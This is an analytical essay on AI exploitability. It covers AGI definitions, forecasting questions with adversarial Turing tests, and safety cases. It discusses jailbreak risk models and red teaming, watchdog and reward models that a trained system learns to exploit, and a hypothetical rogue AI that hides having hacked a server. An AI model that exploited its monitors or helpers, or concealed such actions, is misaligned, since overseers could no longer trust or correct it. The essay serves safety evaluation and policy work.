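A yes-or-no definition needs a threshold as well as two scores. People are the obvious source of one, since they are generally intelligent but can still be exploited. A human-parity clause might require an AGI to be no easier to exploit than a human expert in the same job, when attackers have equal access and make equal effort.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, propose that a useful definition must be feasible, internally consistent and possible to assess. The robustness requirement can be tested against these conditions. Goldfeder and colleagues would probably dislike the requirement even if it met them, because they think people are specialized and seem general to themselves only because they can't see their own blind spots. They want AI research to aim at learning important tasks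 better than people do.

The robustness clause is feasible because typical experts set the standard and so already meet it. It is also consistent, because it requires only that a system be as hard to exploit as a person, and doesn't assume that people are hard to exploit or fully general. Whether anyone can assess it depends on how vague it is and how much testing costs.

**Vagueness.** Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human-level intelligence a shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled standard, and Majumdar adds that people differ too much in ability, education and tools to provide one baseline. For a single job, testers can reduce the problem by using the median result among people employers already trust to do it. For a general system, they would still have to choose a range of jobs, because a cashier and a bank's fraud investigator would set very different baselines.

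Testers would also have to decide what counts as exploitation. The robustness requirement should cover failures of competence, such as when a shopkeeper is talked into giving away the stock. If it also covered failures of policy, such as most jailbreaks, it would mix obedience to a developer's rules with ability.

"Equal access" is the hardest part to define. Nobody can restart a person, so equal access would stop attackers from restarting the agent or training a program against a copy of it. KataGo might then have passed in 2021, when nobody had yet exploited its weakness against rings of stones. The same version would fail today if attackers could use published attacks. Letting them do so seems fair, because fraudsters also use scripts that other criminals have refined on earlier victims. But an unchanged system could then go from passing to failing when someone publishes an attack, so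 a claim of parity would need a date.

The clause is more lenient than the "human robustness" that Tseng and colleagues defined for Go, because it allows strange weaknesses as long as attackers don't succeed more often overall. This partly answers Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection, but strengths elsewhere help an agent only a little, because attackers who are free to choose will target the weakest point they can find.

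One argument against requiring robustness is that testing it would take a lot of work. Suppose attackers succeed against human experts 10% of the time and against an agent 15% of the time. Testers would need about 690 attacks on each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, using the usual formula for comparing two proportions. At eight hours per attack, that is about 11,000 hours for one job, or three times what participants spent on Anthropic's public jailbreak challenge. Testers can attack the same agent hundreds of times and erase its memory in between, but they would need hundreds of human experts, since people who have just been tricked become suspicious. Those experts would also have to agree to be deceived without knowing when.

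These costs are high, but a company that spends billions on training could afford them. Employers already send simulated phishing emails to thousands of staff, which provides a human baseline for at least one kind of attack. Testers could sample a few jobs in which opponents are common, though they would then detect only large differences, such as the one between a shop agent that gives away everything and an ordinary shopkeeper.

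**Moving goalposts.** People tend to raise the standard for intelligence once machines reach it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the example of chess, once seen as a pinnacle of human intellect, and quote a remark attributed to the AI pioneer John McCarthy, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore". A robustness requirement could make it easier to keep raising the standard, because critics can always look for another trick. Requiring only parity with people limits this, since a new trick then counts against the agent only to the extent that it works better on the agent than on people.

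The human baseline can also change. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already more persuasive than people who earned a bonus for persuading, and better AI attackers may make human experts easier to exploit. An agent could then reach parity without improving, because people had become worse at resisting. Testers can guard against this by publishing the attack success rates against both the agent and humans along with the verdict, and by keeping some older attacks in every new test.

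## What a robustness requirement does to AGI forecasts

Some AGI forecasts are for a system that can withstand a person looking for its weaknesses, while others consider only how well the system works. Requiring robustness can only make the forecast date later. How much later is hard to tell from published forecasts, because they also differ in the tasks they include and in who made them.

### An AGI question with an adversary in it

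Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has run one of the best-known AGI forecasts since 2020. In late 2026, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* had about 1,900 forecasters and a median date of 15 April 2030. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site, sets out four things that a single, unified system must do:

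- Pass a two-hour "adversarial" Turing test that includes images and audio. The judges ask questions "designed to advantage human participants" and try "to successfully unmask the computer as an impostor".
- Assemble a detailed model Ferrari from written instructions, using suitable robotic hardware.
- Score highly on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams ranging from high school to professional level.
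- Solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems with its first answer.

This adversary is much weaker than the ones that beat KataGo. The judges have only two hours, one successful demonstration is enough, and the rules don't say whether judges may practice on the same model beforehand. The question can also resolve without a test if the developers make a "confident credible statement" that their system meets the criteria, or if a three-person committee decides it does.

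Metaculus also has a weaker version, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). It has no robotics task, but the system must get past adversarial judges in a Turing test like the one for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest last held in 2019. *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, explains that four judges each questioned a bot and a human for 25 minutes per round, and that a bot had to fool half of them. The post's author thought this was the hardest of the question's four criteria because it was the only adversarial one. Forecasters then gave a 25% chance that a system would meet all four by July 2024. The author found it hard to imagine a system doing so by then, and none did.

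### How much the adversary adds

Both questions include an adversary, so the gap between them doesn't show the effect of adding one. A third question, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), helps because it covers only the Turing test. It requires at least two hours of conversation, with judges and human participants who are experts on AI and its typical failures. The table shows how the median dates on Metaculus have moved.

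| When forecast | Weakly general AI | Adversarial Turing test alone | General AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | | | April 2030 |
| Mid-2025 | May 2027 | | |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | May 2029 | June 2033 |
| Mid-2026 | June 2028 | | |
| Between July and October 2026 | September 2027 | | November 2030 |
| Late 2026 | | | April 2030 |

In October 2025, forecasters expected an AI to pass the long Turing test four years before one met all the criteria for general AI. They must have thought another criterion would take longer, probably the robotics one.

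The same figures roughly limit how much the adversarial test affected the forecast. Forecasters saw a 50% chance that a system would meet every criterion by June 2033, and a slightly more than 25% chance that no AI would have passed the long Turing test by then. If Metaculus had dropped the Turing test from its general question, the chance of a system meeting the remaining criteria by then would therefore have been between 50% and about 76%, or about 67% if the Turing test and the other criteria were independent. These estimates assume that the 175 people who forecast the Turing test agreed with the 1,800 who forecast general AI, and that the separate Turing test is as hard as the one in the general question. The separate test is probably harder, because its judges must be experts.

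A stricter adversary also seems to push forecasts later. The median for weakly general AI, which requires passing the shorter Loebner test and meeting three other criteria, was almost 19 months earlier than the median for the long test. If the forecasters agreed with one another, they expected the longer and better-informed questioning to delay a pass by at least that much, because an AI could pass the Loebner test before it met the other three criteria.

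News about AI has moved the forecast dates even more. In early 2025, the Metaculus forecast for general AI was April 2030. It then slipped by about three years and came back, even though the question included an adversary the whole time.

### Forecasts without an adversary

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", forecasts a milestone whose definition doesn't mention adversaries. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this milestone, called Superhuman AI Researcher, as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. On 10 November 2026, all the authors predicted that this would probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Three months earlier, the author who expected it soonest had given it a 50% chance before 2029.

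Lifland and colleagues' main new evidence came from METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues then dated the milestone using several methods, and most results fell between February 2027 and mid-2028. The methods extrapolate from measures such as the share of research tasks that AI can do and how much it speeds up the staff. None of these measures covers how well the system would perform against someone trying to mislead it.

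The forecast for this milestone is more than two years earlier than Metaculus's median for general AI, but the adversary can't be the only reason for the difference. Metaculus requires a system to build a model car and pass as human, and a research system doesn't need to do either. The forecasts also come from different people, and six authors who work closely together may make the same mistakes.

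A forecast by the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel shows how large these other differences can be. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that the panel of experts and experienced forecasters defined AGI as a system that outperforms the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times the human cost. Their median date was 2050, twenty years later than Metaculus's, although LEAP's definition requires neither an adversarial test nor a robot. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and METR's estimate, but events since then are unlikely to explain the twenty-year gap.

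Milestones that don't mention adversaries can still require some robustness to them. For example, Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, and some of that work involves opponents.

### The record of earlier forecasts

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, started a contest to forecast AI progress on four benchmarks. One of them, a version of CIFAR-10, measured robustness. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small pictures in ten categories, and in the robust version an attacker can change every pixel slightly to make a classifier choose the wrong category. The table shows the forecasts for June 2022 and the best results by then.

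| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 under attack | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

The robustness benchmark was the only one on which progress fell short of the forecast. But the shortfall was small and within the range forecasters considered plausible, whereas the results on MATH and MMLU were outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The contest is therefore strong evidence that forecasters underestimated progress in mathematics and general knowledge, but only weak evidence that they overestimated progress in robustness.

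A year later, *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reviewed MATH and MMLU but not robustness. The best result on MATH had reached 69.6%, compared with an original forecast of 21%. Steinhardt ranked Metaculus's forecasts about level with his own and ahead of the three other groups' forecasts. That is a reason to take Metaculus seriously on AI benchmarks, but neither MATH nor MMLU contained an adversary.

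Leading models passed 90% on both MATH and MMLU in 2024, but robust image recognition has improved much more slowly. Researchers did not reach the 70.4% forecast for 2022 until 2023. A 2024 model from Bartoldson and colleagues raised the record to about 74%. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed that model as first on RobustBench, the standard ranking.

Robust models are also still less accurate on ordinary inputs. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust CIFAR-10 classifiers with standard ones of the same design, and the robust ones scored 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points lower on unaltered pictures.

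The same lag may not apply to AI agents. Companies have invested heavily in mathematics and exam knowledge, while few products depend on CIFAR-10. Developers have a much stronger commercial reason to protect agents from prompt injection, and models have quickly become better at resisting it.

### Longer tasks and chosen tasks

METR's time horizons are among the most common evidence in AGI forecasts. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The 80% horizon, which uses a stricter success rate, is much shorter.

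METR estimates time horizons by fitting an S-shaped curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. Huxiu reports a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes for GPT-6 Astra. If both figures lie on such a curve, and the curve holds at higher success rates, Astra's 99% horizon would be only about 20 seconds. This is a long extrapolation, but it suggests that a model can be far from dependable even when nobody is attacking it.

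A horizon also doesn't distinguish unreliability from exploitability. Suppose two agents each complete 80% of one-hour tasks. The first has a one-in-five chance of failing any task, while the second always succeeds at four types of task and always fails at a fifth. They have the same 80% horizon, but if an opponent chooses the task, the first still succeeds 80% of the time and the second always fails. Doubling the second agent's horizon wouldn't help it against this opponent if it still failed the same type of task.

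Horizons have weaknesses even for forecasting milestones that involve no adversary. The AI Futures Project originally used them to forecast an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one author's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. But in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear which horizon would correspond to the milestone, or whether any finite one would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers.

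### Two opposite mistakes

A forecaster who counts only robust systems as AGI may give a late date and overlook what happens before it. A reader commenting on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a forecasting group's post about its AGI estimates, objected to using an adversarial Turing test because judges might still find ways to tell an AI from a person long after AI had transformed the economy or become able to take over the world. An AI that reads only its operator's files can speed up research even if any stranger could fool it. Poor robustness can also make a capable system more dangerous, because criminals can jailbreak it. A government that waited for a robust AGI before preparing could be years too late.

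The opposite mistake is to ignore robustness and assume that a capable system will soon work unsupervised. Suppose an agent that approves refunds saves a shop $2 per request, and each successful fraud costs $200. The agent saves money overall only while successful frauds make up less than 1% of requests. The fraud rate might stay well below that in a trial, then rise above it within days once customers share a trick that works. The shop would have to bring back human approval, and a forecast based on the trial would have put the automation of that job too early.

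Robustness doesn't guarantee deployment either. The same reader pointed out that an AI could pass an adversarial test and still have little economic effect because of regulation or because it cost more than human workers. Companies also deploy exploitable systems when they can afford the losses, as banks do with payment cards.

### Forecasting two dates

Forecasters can avoid both mistakes by giving one date for capability and another for capability under attack. The two questions should have the same tasks and the same standard of ordinary performance, so that only the adversary differs. LEAP's definition could supply both, as in this example:

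| | Capability | Capability under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 200 tasks sampled from non-physical jobs | The same tasks |
| Conditions | Ordinary clients and materials | Skilled attackers study the frozen system for six weeks, then try to make it fail |
| Human comparison | Experts do the same tasks | Experts face attackers with equal access |
| Resolves when | The system outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost | The system meets the first standard, and attackers succeed no more often against it than against the experts |

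The second question resolves only when a single system passes both the ordinary test and the attack test, so its date can't be earlier than the first question's. If separate systems counted, a developer could pass the ordinary test with a capable model and the attack test with a cautious one that refuses difficult work.

The rules must also say which tools the system may use. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 84.3% on MATH when it could run code, compared with the 69.6% that Steinhardt counted under rules that forbade calculators. The attackers need tools too. They should be able to train programs against a copy of the system during the six weeks, and only the system's failures of competence should count.

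Someone may find a new attack after a system passes. To reduce the chance of counting an early pass that was a fluke, a second team could repeat the test six months later, using any attacks published in the meantime. The forecasting question would resolve to the date of the first test only if the same system passed both.

Someone also has to run the tests. The Loebner Prize ended years ago, so Metaculus's weaker question has no regular contest to settle it. A funder should commit to paying for the tests before forecasting begins, and the questions should not accept a developer's statement in place of test results. Lee makes a similar complaint about the *State of AI Report 2026*, whose last prediction is "AGI 2027", with no definition to score it by. That report's own policy is to score every condition of a prediction, not just the easiest, and the attack question should follow the same rule.

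Forecasters could also predict the gap between the dates directly. Metaculus already asks how many months will separate weakly general AI from superintelligence, and its median forecast in 2026 was 28.1. A reader of the Loebner post argued that fully automated AI research would soon produce a system able to pass the adversarial test. If so, the gap between capability and robustness might last only months, because automated researchers could also improve defenses. But attackers would have better AI too, and in image recognition the gap has lasted for years.

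## What exploitability means for safety cases

A developer about to release an AI system has to show that it is safe with its current weaknesses, even if more robust systems may arrive soon. One way is to make a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. The method formally began in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and engineers are supposed to keep a safety case up to date from the start of development until they retire the system. How much exploitability matters to a safety case depends on the kind of argument it uses.

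### Inability and safeguards

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) describes four arguments a developer could make that a system is safe. The developer could argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting (inability), that the restrictions around it prevent it from causing one (control), or that it reliably behaves well even though it could cause one (trustworthiness). If the system is too complex for people to judge, the developer could rely on credible AI advisers (deference).

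*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses a simpler division for misuse. A developer shows either that a model lacks a dangerous capability or that safeguards keep people from misusing it. A safeguard argument usually combines control and trustworthiness, because developers put filters around a model and also train it to refuse.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out an inability argument for cyberattacks. Some of them worked at the UK institute now called UK AISI. Their template has four main parts:

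- **Claims** run from the general to the specific. Near the top is the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Near the bottom is a claim that testers can check, such as that the model scored no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice on a set of tasks.
- **Arguments** connect the claims. For instance, failing the tasks shows that the model can't find real vulnerabilities, provided the tasks are realistic enough.
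- **Evidence** includes test results and expert opinion.
- **Defeaters** are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence. One is that a company eager to release its model might choose tasks the model does badly.

An inability argument has to hold "even absent any safeguards". Testers therefore give the model tools, train it on examples of the tasks and otherwise help it as much as they can. If they don't try hard enough, they may conclude that the model lacks an ability it has. Clymer and Gabrieli's team recommends a margin of safety, such as showing that the model also fails much easier versions of the tasks.

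Exploitability doesn't support this argument. A model that customers can talk into giving away a shop's stock could still help a hacker, because a hacker who wants its help has no reason to trick it into failing. Similarly, KataGo loses to amateurs who know how to attack its rings of stones, but it would still be an excellent adviser to anyone playing Go. Gullibility can even increase the risk of misuse, since a hacker can exploit it to get past the model's refusals.

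A safeguard argument, by contrast, depends on robustness, because it is an argument that people can't get the model to do harm that it is capable of doing.

### From hours of effort to a level of risk

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through a safeguard argument for an imaginary AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. By a novice they mean someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The developer estimates the risk in four steps:

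1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent what a novice would need to ask.
2. A red team, whose members earn money for getting past the safeguards, tries to get useful answers. The developer records how long each member takes.
3. The developer adds time for obstacles it tests separately, such as having to open a new account after a ban.
4. It compares the total with how long novices would be willing to spend.

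The last step uses a formula for the expected damage per year:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how much time people spend on an attempt, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. Safeguards lower the risk by delaying success. If a stage of the project takes 60 days with an unprotected model and jailbreaking adds 40, a novice has the same chance of success after 100 days as after 60 days with the unprotected model. The developer subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant, and the difference has to stay below a threshold.

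The result depends on how good the red team is. If its members give up early, the safeguards look stronger than they are. Clymer and Weinbaum's team therefore wants red-teamers to be more skilled than the average novice attacker, have at least the same resources, and own no shares in the company. They call their formula a toy model with very uncertain inputs.

The effort needed to find a jailbreak also doesn't determine the risk on its own. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year try to misuse a model and that half of those still trying give up every ten hours. If a jailbreak takes 40 hours to find, one person in 16 will find one, or about 60 people a year.

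If these people keep their jailbreaks to themselves, about 63 get through each year. Now suppose one finder in 20 publishes the method, which then works for everyone until the developer repairs the model. If n people a year would find a jailbreak unaided, the average wait for a published one is w = 365 × 20/n days. If repairs take d days, a published jailbreak is available for a fraction d/(d + w) of the year. Everyone who tries during that time gets through, as does one in 16 of the rest. The table shows how many people get through in a year.

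| Attackers per year | Hours to find a jailbreak | Nobody shares | Shared, repaired in 1 day | Shared, repaired in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 | 63 | 70 | 254 |
| 2,000 | 40 | 125 | 157 | 761 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 4 | 4 | 20 |

Sharing jailbreaks quadruples the number of attackers who get through if repairs take a month, but adds little if they take a day. Doubling the number of attackers doubles the number who get through when nobody shares. When attackers share and repairs are slow, it triples that number, because more people are looking for jailbreaks and more are ready to copy them. Doubling the effort needed to find a jailbreak helps most, since it discourages nearly everyone who would have found one.

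Suppose also that one in 10,000 of those who get through causes a disaster, and that the developer's threshold is one disaster per century, or 0.01 a year. With 1,000 attackers and a 40-hour jailbreak, the expected number of disasters is about 0.006 a year if nobody shares the jailbreak, and 0.025 if they share it and repairs take a month. With the same red-team result, the safety case can therefore succeed or fail. With 2,000 attackers, the expected number exceeds the threshold even if nobody shares.

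Clymer and Weinbaum's team accounts for shared jailbreaks by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats every safeguard. In their example, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, because a novice still has a long project to finish. A developer that can repair the model or restrict access within one month would finish before then. Both periods are illustrative, and the argument fails for harms that take only a few days. It also fails if anyone can download the model, because the developer can't recall the copies. A repair may not last, as KataGo's developers found when new versions of the cyclic attack beat their defenses.

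### Why random testing misses what a search finds

Testing a model on a large random sample of ordinary requests is an impractical substitute for red teaming when failures are rare. Testers need at least n random trials to be reasonably confident that the model fails less than once in n uses.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, give the example of a self-driving car company that considers one crash bad enough to outweigh 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to test-drive the car for at least 100 million miles, and it would need about 300 million miles without a crash to be 95% confident that the crash rate is low enough.

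Uesato and colleagues searched for failures instead. They trained a neural network to predict which starting conditions would make an AI agent fail. The finished agent failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so they used records from earlier in its training, when it failed more often. They then drew many starting conditions at random, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated this until the agent failed.

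In one simulation, the agent had to keep a humanoid body standing. Random testing took a median of 110,000 attempts to find a fall, and the search took 33. In a driving simulation, the medians were 1,000 for random testing and 5 for the search. If an agent falls once in 110,000 attempts on average, a tester who runs 110,000 random attempts still has a 37% chance of seeing no falls. The search can also miss failures unlike any that the agent made during training.

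A search also exaggerates how often a system fails in ordinary use, because it concentrates on hard cases. Uesato and colleagues correct for this by giving less weight to results from conditions the search chose more often than they normally occur. The corrected rate is right for estimating accidents, but a safeguard argument must use the failure rate on the worst input, because an attacker can make a rare failure happen every time.

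Even a good search can only show that the worst case is at least as bad as what it found. Clymer and Gabrieli's team warns that users may together put far more effort into finding jailbreaks than the evaluators did. The developer's red team therefore has to keep searching after release.

### When the safeguards are models too

Many safeguards are themselves AI models, such as a "watchdog" model that checks everything an agent does. A control argument can assume the worst about the agent and its users, but it has to assume the watchdog is reliable, and the developer must justify that assumption separately.

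The research nonprofit FAR.AI extended this concern from monitoring to training in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). The essay calls the model that acts in the world the "main" system and the models that help train or check it "helpers". In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, people rate a model's answers, a helper called a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the main system trains to get high predicted ratings. The argument has four steps:

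1. Machine-learning systems are exploitable, and this will probably remain true of much more capable ones.
2. Most plans for aligning a powerful AI system rely on helpers.
3. Training rewards the main system for anything that raises the helper's score, including answers that the helper wrongly rates highly.
4. The main system will therefore learn to exploit the helper's mistakes instead of learning what people wanted.

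The third step doesn't require the main system to have hostile intent, because ordinary training searches for exploits. The essay cites reward models that gave high scores to gibberish. Developers commonly limit this problem by penalizing the main system for straying too far from how it behaved before this training.

The danger depends on how the developer uses the helper. The essay rates the risk as high when the helper's score is the training goal, and as low to medium when the main system only imitates human examples or when the helper only inspects the finished system. But a company that has spent heavily on training is unlikely to discard a system that fails one inspection. It will probably adjust the training and try again, which gives the system more chances to pass by fooling the helper.

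A reader of the essay replied that ordinary training from human feedback degrades gradually as the reward model becomes less robust. The reward model only has to be right about the kinds of answers the main system currently gives. If the system starts to exploit a mistake, the bad answers will appear in the next batch that people rate, and the reward model will learn to mark them down. On this view, a less robust reward model mainly means that the developer has to pay for more human ratings. The reader added that larger models seem to need fewer ratings, so the problem should shrink.

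One of the essay's authors partly accepted this, but thought the number of extra ratings could be enormous if people had to correct most mistakes one by one. They also pointed out that models deliberately trained against attacks are still vulnerable, so it's unclear why human feedback would do better by accident.

The reply works best when people can recognize a bad answer. It is much weaker when developers use helpers to judge work that people can't check, because the main system could exploit the helpers without anyone noticing. A safety case that relies on helpers should include evidence that they hold up against the system they supervise as well as against human attackers.

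### Flaws as a weapon against a rogue system

Exploitability might support an inability argument after all if the worry is that an AI system will act against its operators. A system that people can reliably fool may be unable to carry out a plan while they try to stop it. Another comment on the FAR.AI essay suggested that such a system would have trouble keeping secrets, because testers might trick it into revealing that it had hacked a server. The commenter also considered using adversarial examples against an army of robots, but doubted this would work.

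The idea has some value for testing. If a model is hiding something, a jailbreak may be one of the few ways to find out, and a single confession that testers can verify would be important evidence. But there are several reasons not to rely on it in a safety case:

- **Other people can use the flaw.** A criminal, or another AI system, could exploit the same weakness to take control of a system that had been behaving well.
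- **The flaw may disappear when people need it.** One of the essay's authors expected that a sufficiently advanced system would make itself robust. The period in which a system is dangerous enough to need such tests but still has the flaw might be short.
- **People have to find it first.** Researchers discovered KataGo's weakness by running a copy of its network as often as they liked. A rogue system might not give its operators that chance.
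- **A tricked system isn't necessarily a safe one.** A prompt that derails an agent's plan could also make it do something unpredictable.

Developers could try to keep the benefit for themselves by building in a weakness that is hard for anyone else to discover. But if the secret leaked, everyone who learned it could control every copy of the model. The commenter who proposed using flaws this way still thought solving robustness would do more good than harm.

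A shutdown mechanism outside the agent's control serves the same purpose better. Operators can test it before release, and it doesn't depend on the agent remaining easy to trick. A safety case could count flaws that humans can find as an extra source of warning, but it should still hold if those flaws disappear.

### What official texts require

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, comes with a report on managing the risks of AI agents. One of the report's ten principles is adversarial resilience, defined as the capacity to "withstand, detect, and recover from adversarial exploitation". This is broader than robustness because a system that fails can still partly satisfy it by recovering quickly. The speed of recovery corresponds to the repair time in the numerical example.

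The report recommends that model developers attack a model before releasing it, that companies building agents keep attacking those agents as their abilities change, and that companies deploying agents test the particular tools they connect. A separate principle, interruptibility, calls for ways to stop an agent that the agent can't tamper with. None of this is binding, and the Consensus describes itself as a scientific document, not a policy one.

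Under the European Commission's text of *Article 15*, the European Union's AI Act legally requires high-risk systems to withstand outsiders who exploit weaknesses in them to change what the systems do, what they produce or how well they work. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, so the requirement covers many systems that nobody would call AGI.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", have a different duty. Article 55 requires them to conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce that risk. Recital 114, part of the Act's introductory text, calls for this testing particularly before a model is first put on the market, and allows either internal or independent testers. The Act therefore uses capability to decide which models need this testing, and being easy to exploit doesn't exempt a model.

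Neither article specifies how many hours an attack should take or what share of attacks may succeed. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, analyze both and find shortcomings that they hope technical standards will address. Those standards are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

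The delay is one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have had a duty to test them since August 2025. Without a standard, these developers largely have to decide for themselves how skilled the attackers should be and how long to let them try.
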